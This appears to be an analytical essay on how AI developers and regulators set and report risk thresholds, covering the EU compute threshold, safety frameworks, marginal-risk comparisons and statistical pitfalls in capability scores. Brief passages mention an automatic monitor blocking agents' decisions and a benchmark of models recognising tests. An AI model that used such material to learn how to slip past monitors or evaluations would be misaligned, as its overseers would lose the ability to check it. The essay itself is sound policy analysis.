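The formula treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, but a similar rule works for capabilities that come in degrees. Suppose safeguards cost 2, and the harm they prevent rises evenly with the model's success rate at simulated attacks, from 0 for a model that never succeeds to 10 for one that always does. The safeguards are worth their cost once the success rate passes 20 per cent. If they cost only 1, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, even though the models had not changed.

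The threshold therefore marks where an action becomes worthwhile, not where the capability begins, and different actions can have different thresholds. If monitoring a model is worthwhile above a 5 per cent probability of danger, and delaying its release only above 50 per cent, a developer who puts the probability at 20 per cent should release the model and monitor it. This doesn't imply that the model both has and lacks the capability.

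### What a fixed line adds

A developer that estimated the probability and consequences afresh for each model would be doing so just when it most wanted to release the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies have an incentive to underestimate risk. If a company sets a limit in advance, outsiders can see whether it later changes the limit, although the incentive remains.

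Outsiders can check a company's decision only if the threshold is clear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety policies of 12 AI developers with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable conditions. This vagueness can matter in law, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

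*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks", meaning enough extra help to attackers. One test at Magic, a smaller company, is whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. Measuring that cost would be difficult, but both sides of a dispute would at least know what they were trying to measure. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

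Lawmakers face the same choice between numbers and words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott contrasts a speed limit with a rule against careless driving. The speed limit is clear in most cases and applies equally to every driver. But no single measurement covers all the ways to drive carelessly, so traffic law usually includes both kinds of rule. Endicott adds that lawmakers tend to avoid ordinary vague phrases such as "driving very fast". They either set a number or use an abstract standard, such as "reasonable care", which requires the people applying it to work out what the rule is for.

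Abstract standards can guide behaviour fairly well. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends them and argues that the rule of law doesn't always require precise rules. He uses a 1917 Ohio case about a law that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is a standard of this kind, and it can cover forms of help that nobody thought of when writing a test.

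However, an abstract standard doesn't escape the sorites paradox. Suppose driving on bald tyres counts as careless. Endicott points out that no sensible theory of careless driving could make one molecule of rubber the difference between a careless driver and a careful one. But he also argues, in his book *Vagueness in Law*, that judges have a duty to resolve disputes even when the law doesn't determine the answer.

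A driver who disagrees with the police about whether their driving was careless can ask a court to decide. An AI company that writes its own voluntary policy usually also decides what the policy's standards mean. A precise threshold is therefore more valuable in such a policy than in a law that courts interpret.

### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes any model with "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

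A developer can predict how much computation training a model will take much more easily than it can predict what the finished model will be able to do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they come to expect that it will. Providers can often forecast this before training begins, because they have to allocate computing power in advance.

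Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can challenge it with evidence that its model's capabilities don't create such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), but the burden of proof is on the provider (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

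This arrangement is a compromise between conflicting aims. *Marry Me a Little*, an article on precision in law, lists precise language, equal treatment of like cases and room for justified exceptions as parts of the rule of law, and argues that nobody can fully achieve them all at once. The EU's presumption sets a precise number and allows exceptions in both directions, which makes it fairer to unusual models but less predictable.

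Even a precise number requires interpretation. In 1951, an English court considered a law requiring vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop wasn't a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, partly because iron wheels could damage the road surface that the law was meant to protect. Similarly, regulators need to decide which computation counts as training. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, which explains the Act's threshold for training computation, includes the computation used to fine-tune a model and to generate artificial training data. Otherwise, a developer could keep its total down by using another model to produce much of the training material.

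### Arbitrariness, gaming and obsolescence

Two models trained with 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations may be almost identical, but the law presumes systemic risk in only one of them. More careful wording wouldn't solve this problem. *Vagueness in Law* (2016), a chapter with the same title as Endicott's book, argues that such problems arise because the law has to draw boundaries across phenomena that change continuously.

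A regulator can defend a sharp threshold by arguing that some line is necessary and that several would have been reasonable, as with speed limits. This justifies having a line, but it doesn't make every number reasonable. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission raised the threshold that helps identify general-purpose models from 10^22 operations in its draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final version. A tenfold change could bring many more developers under the rules or leave them out. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI.

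The exact location of each line matters less when there are several tiers. Suppose crossing a single line brings duties that cost a developer 10 units. A regulator could instead draw five lines, each adding duties that cost 2 units. A model just above a line would face only slightly stricter rules than a model just below it, and a developer would gain less by stopping short of the line. The EU has two main tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure.

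Different tiers can also use different kinds of measurement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using training compute as a first filter to decide which models need close examination, and capability tests to decide which need safeguards. A mistake at the first stage does little harm if it only leads to an unnecessary test, but the compute threshold has to be low enough to catch any model that might be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that companies' policies also typically use two types of threshold in sequence.

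Google DeepMind's safety framework includes early-warning levels below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an early-warning level, the company prepares, because a later version might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Suppose the critical score on a hacking test is 75 per cent, scores rise by at most 5 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to install. The developer needs five months' warning, and scores could rise by up to 25 points in that time, so the early-warning level should be no higher than 50 per cent.

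This calculation fails if progress speeds up. On the 100-step task, success rises by 11 points when the error rate halves once and by 24 points when it halves again. An early-warning level based on errors per step would be more reliable, because those errors might keep halving at a steady rate while success on the whole task suddenly climbed. Evaluators also need to leave a margin for sampling error and better elicitation.

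Compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10^25-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more computing power for each task. Recital 111 calls the EU's figure an "initial threshold" and says it should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it without a new Act of the European Parliament.

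Letting companies revise a threshold can also make it easier to weaken. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish and explain their changes. Reviewing thresholds at fixed dates is one safeguard, because it makes it harder for a company to move a threshold just as a model approaches it. An urgent change might still be necessary, but the company would have to explain why the change couldn't wait for the next review.

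### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold sets a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues describe one for cybercrime, which might require that a model not raise the probability of a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a threshold is defined directly in terms of what people care about, and it accounts for defences as well as capabilities. If companies repaired their software faster, the same model might become less dangerous without losing any skill.

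Aviation regulators already use risk thresholds. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website with the same title as Koessler's paper, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The article warns against assuming that a similar threshold would work for advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that there is little historical data, AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and interactions between AI and society are hard to model. If a risk estimate is the product of four factors, and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 81 times too high or too low.

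Jackson and colleagues propose estimating cyber risks with Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. Their phishing example includes how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, and how much AI helps defenders. Such a network makes each assumption easier to inspect and update, but it can't make up for missing data.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. For example, suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 per cent annual chance of a major cyberattack made possible by a model. It expects ten groups a year to try, and estimates that each group's chance of success is one-fiftieth of the model's success rate in a simulated attack. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent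 of simulations, each group has a 0.1 per cent chance and the total risk is about 1 per cent a year, so the capability threshold should be 5 per cent.

If the estimate of one-fiftieth is too low by a factor of three, the threshold should be about 1.7 per cent, and if it is too high by the same factor, the threshold should be 15 per cent. The capability threshold is therefore no more certain than the estimates behind it. But the regulator can publish those estimates and let others criticise them before anyone knows how a particular model will score. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators should ultimately set those thresholds.

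## When do descriptions by degree mislead?

A developer can avoid arguing about where to put a threshold by reporting a score and how much it has risen. This gives people more information than a yes or no, but they may still misread it. They can forget what the developer is comparing the model with, treat every point as equally important, overlook differences that an average hides, or assume that one score measures one ability.

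### Small steps that escape review

Suppose a developer reviews a model's safety only if the model scores at least 5 points higher than the previous one. The next eight releases improve by 4 points each, so the score climbs from 40 to 72 per cent without a review. Every comparison was accurate, but the baseline rose with each release.

If the developer instead compares each release with the last model it reviewed, the second release is 8 points ahead and triggers a review, as do the fourth, sixth and eighth. But a reviewer who asks only whether the model is much more dangerous than the last one reviewed may answer "no" all four times. The reviewer also needs a fixed reference point, such as a cut score or the results of a particular older model.

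The same problem affects measurements of how fast AI is progressing. If progress sped up by 10 per cent every quarter, comparing each quarter with the previous one would show only a modest change, but after two years progress would be more than twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoided this by using a fixed period as its baseline. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

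Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A series of small, unanalysed releases should therefore trigger an analysis eventually. But the policy doesn't define "significantly", and a system card can count as an analysis, so a short discussion in every system card could gradually raise the baseline for comparison.

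Each Risk Report must also describe notable changes in safeguards since the previous one. Someone who suspects that the safeguards have slowly weakened can compare the latest report with the first. Outsiders may also lack the evidence to check a company's reasoning. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions.

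### Comparisons with rival models

Developers sometimes judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what other models and tools already make possible. Amazon's threshold for hacking, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Companies might agree to add safeguards only to models that would raise attackers' success rate by at least 10 points over the best public tools. If that rate starts at 20 per cent and five companies release models one after another, each adding 8 points, attackers will end up succeeding 60 per cent of the time, even though the rule required no safeguards for any of the five models.

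One good reason to consider marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The main objection to marginal comparisons is that they make rising danger seem normal. Each company can cite its rivals' releases to justify its own, and its release then becomes part of the next company's baseline. A company may also underestimate its marginal risk if its rivals' models have stronger safeguards, because attackers can't get the same help from those models.

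Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These rules make it harder to use the argument without disclosing it, but they don't limit the total risk.

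A fixed reference point would show the overall increase. In the example, the second model raises attackers' success rate to 36 per cent, 16 points above the original 20, so it would need safeguards. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline. It compares a model's help with what a team could do in, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so better rival models would not change the baseline.

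An old baseline no longer describes what attackers could do without the new model. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know that, so it should report comparisons with both the old baseline and a current one.

### Percentage points of unequal size

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the prototype R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, and a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

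Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. Equal improvements in Claude needn't produce equal increases in that share, so it may not rise by another 25 points in the next six months even if Claude keeps improving at the same rate.

Suppose each piece of work is rated by how much of it Claude can do, the ratings follow a bell curve, and Claude "leads" any work rated above a fixed cutoff. If Claude led exactly 1 per cent of the work in February, the cutoff was 2.33 standard deviations above the average rating. By August it was 0.64 above, so the average had risen by about 1.7 standard deviations. If the average rose by the same amount again, the cutoff would be about 1.04 standard deviations below it, and Claude would lead about 85 per cent of the work.

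| Equal rises in the average rating | Share that Claude leads | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (February) | 1% | |
| One (August) | 26% | 25 |
| Two | 85% | 59 |
| Three | 99.7% | 15 |

This illustrates how the units work and is not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the February figure, which Anthropic gave only as less than 1 per cent. If that figure were 0.1 per cent, the same reasoning would give 96 per cent instead of 85. The ratings also may not follow a bell curve. If a quarter of the work were routine and the rest required much better judgement than Claude has, the index could stay near 26 per cent for a long time.

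Anthropic could check the bell-curve assumption against its own records. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. If the August figure was exactly 90 per cent, a bell curve implies that the February figure was about 34 per cent. A very different February figure would count against the assumption.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own caveats that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. One risk is that a newer model might rate the same work more generously. Anthropic could test for this by having the August rater re-rate a sample of work from February. It could also publish separate results for different kinds of research. Epoch AI has published a list of over sixty AI research tasks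 and rated how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. A similar list from Anthropic would show which work Claude had started to lead.

Even a perfectly measured share wouldn't show how fast AI is progressing. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes delegating tasks from automating a whole process, and both from faster progress. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and that the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own development, and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

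METR's later estimate is evidence that progress has sped up, and METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR reached this conclusion by studying progress more directly, and the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent could not have established it.

Equal gains in more technical measures can also have very different effects. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which is calculated from pre-training loss. On its main dataset, log-perplexity (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI associates the last drop with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, but acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which value.

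In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages and to reasoning models. Someone who used perplexity as a general measure of ability would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

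### Averages that hide extremes

Two models can have the same average score and pose very different risks. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on simulated attacks against four kinds of target:

| Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Company websites | 40% | 10% |
| Mobile phones | 40% | 10% |
| Office networks | 40% | 45% |
| Power station controls | 40% | 95% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

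An attacker who wants to shut down a power station would much prefer model B. If a successful attack on a power station did 20 times as much damage as one on any other target, attacking each target once would do about twice as much expected damage with model B as with model A. A model with uneven abilities is at a disadvantage when a task requires every ability, but here a single strong ability is enough.

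The simplest remedy is to report the score for each category as well as the average, and to set a separate cut score for any category where success could cause serious harm. Evaluators should retest unusually high scores on new tasks, because testing a model in many categories, like testing many checkpoints, will sometimes produce a high score by luck.

Recent evidence suggests that real models have uneven abilities. Anthropic's Economic Index report finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Its success also varies by occupation, and the report finds it proficient at large parts of the work in only some jobs, such as data entry keyer and database architect.

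Overall ratings can make leading models look almost interchangeable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a site where people compare models' answers, on which the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all rated between 1,481 and 1,503 in March 2026. Under the usual rating formula, people should prefer the highest-rated of the four to the lowest-rated only about 53 per cent of the time. The report concludes that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, which the overall rating does not measure separately.

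A low average rate can also amount to a large number of events. Mint reports that in August 2026 an automatic monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's AI agents, or 0.002 per cent. The agents made more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. The system's safety depends on how serious the blocked decisions were and on what the monitor missed, which neither figure measures.

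### One word for several abilities

Calling one model "more situationally aware" than another can mislead because it implies that awareness has a single scale, like height, and it may not have one. On two of the AwarenessBench abilities, for example, higher-scoring models tended to do worse. Evaluators can look for a single scale by checking whether one underlying ability explains the pattern of results across many models.

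Factor analysis can check whether a single ability accounts for the correlations between tests. Suppose four tests depend on one ability and have nothing else in common. If the first test has a correlation of 0.9 with that ability and the second has a correlation of 0.8, their correlation with each other should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The same rule should predict the correlation between every other pair.

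Suppose that, among four tests, tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do tests 3 and 4, while every other pair has a correlation of 0.1. If one ability underlay all four tests, the product of the correlations for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 should equal the product for pairs 1–3 and 2–4. The first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.01, so an evaluator should conclude that the tests measure at least two abilities and report two scores.

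Item response models instead fit the S-shaped capability curve to answers to individual questions, with a single θ for each AI model. If a single scale is enough, two AI models with the same θ should have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. Suppose two AI models recognise the same number of tests overall, but one does much better on multiple-choice questions and the other on realistic emails. A single θ for each may predict their totals well, but it can't describe this difference.

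The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an item response model to combine many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, Anthropic has its own version based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Such a score doesn't prove that a single scale exists, because the method assigns each model one number even when the fit is poor.

Studies of language models have found both a strong general factor and signs of separate abilities. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained the results better than a single factor did. They identified the three as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that one dimension explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Claude models stood out on a second dimension because they were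 relatively strong at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

A strong general factor doesn't necessarily mean that models have one general ability. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Similarly, developers usually improve many abilities at once when they build a larger model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar size and age, but they also need many independent models. The 18 models tested on AwarenessBench are too few to show reliably how 15 abilities are related.

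Even if one scale puts models in the right order, its units may be arbitrary. Suppose a model family's θ rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 over three years, so progress looks steady. An evaluator could relabel those values 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adjust the formula to match. The new version would predict every test result equally well, but progress would seem to accelerate. A claim that progress has doubled therefore needs units that have meaning outside the test, such as the effective scale in Anthropic's policy.

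### When a graded report is better than a verdict

These errors are reasons to report degrees carefully, but replacing degrees with a yes-or-no verdict can hide more. In both February and August 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area of its research, even though the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between those months.

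A verdict about the end point may also leave out dangers that arise earlier. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Estimates of how much AI had accelerated different kinds of work would have been more useful than an answer about full automation.

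A graded estimate is also more informative when the range of plausible values includes the threshold. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Readers who see the interval as well as her conclusion can judge how uncertain the estimate is and decide whether a substantial chance of doubling is enough to justify precautions.

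Forecasters need scores because a verdict of "can" or "cannot" hides gradual improvement. If the pass mark is 75 per cent, successive models that score 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent all receive the verdict "cannot", which gives no warning that the next model may pass.
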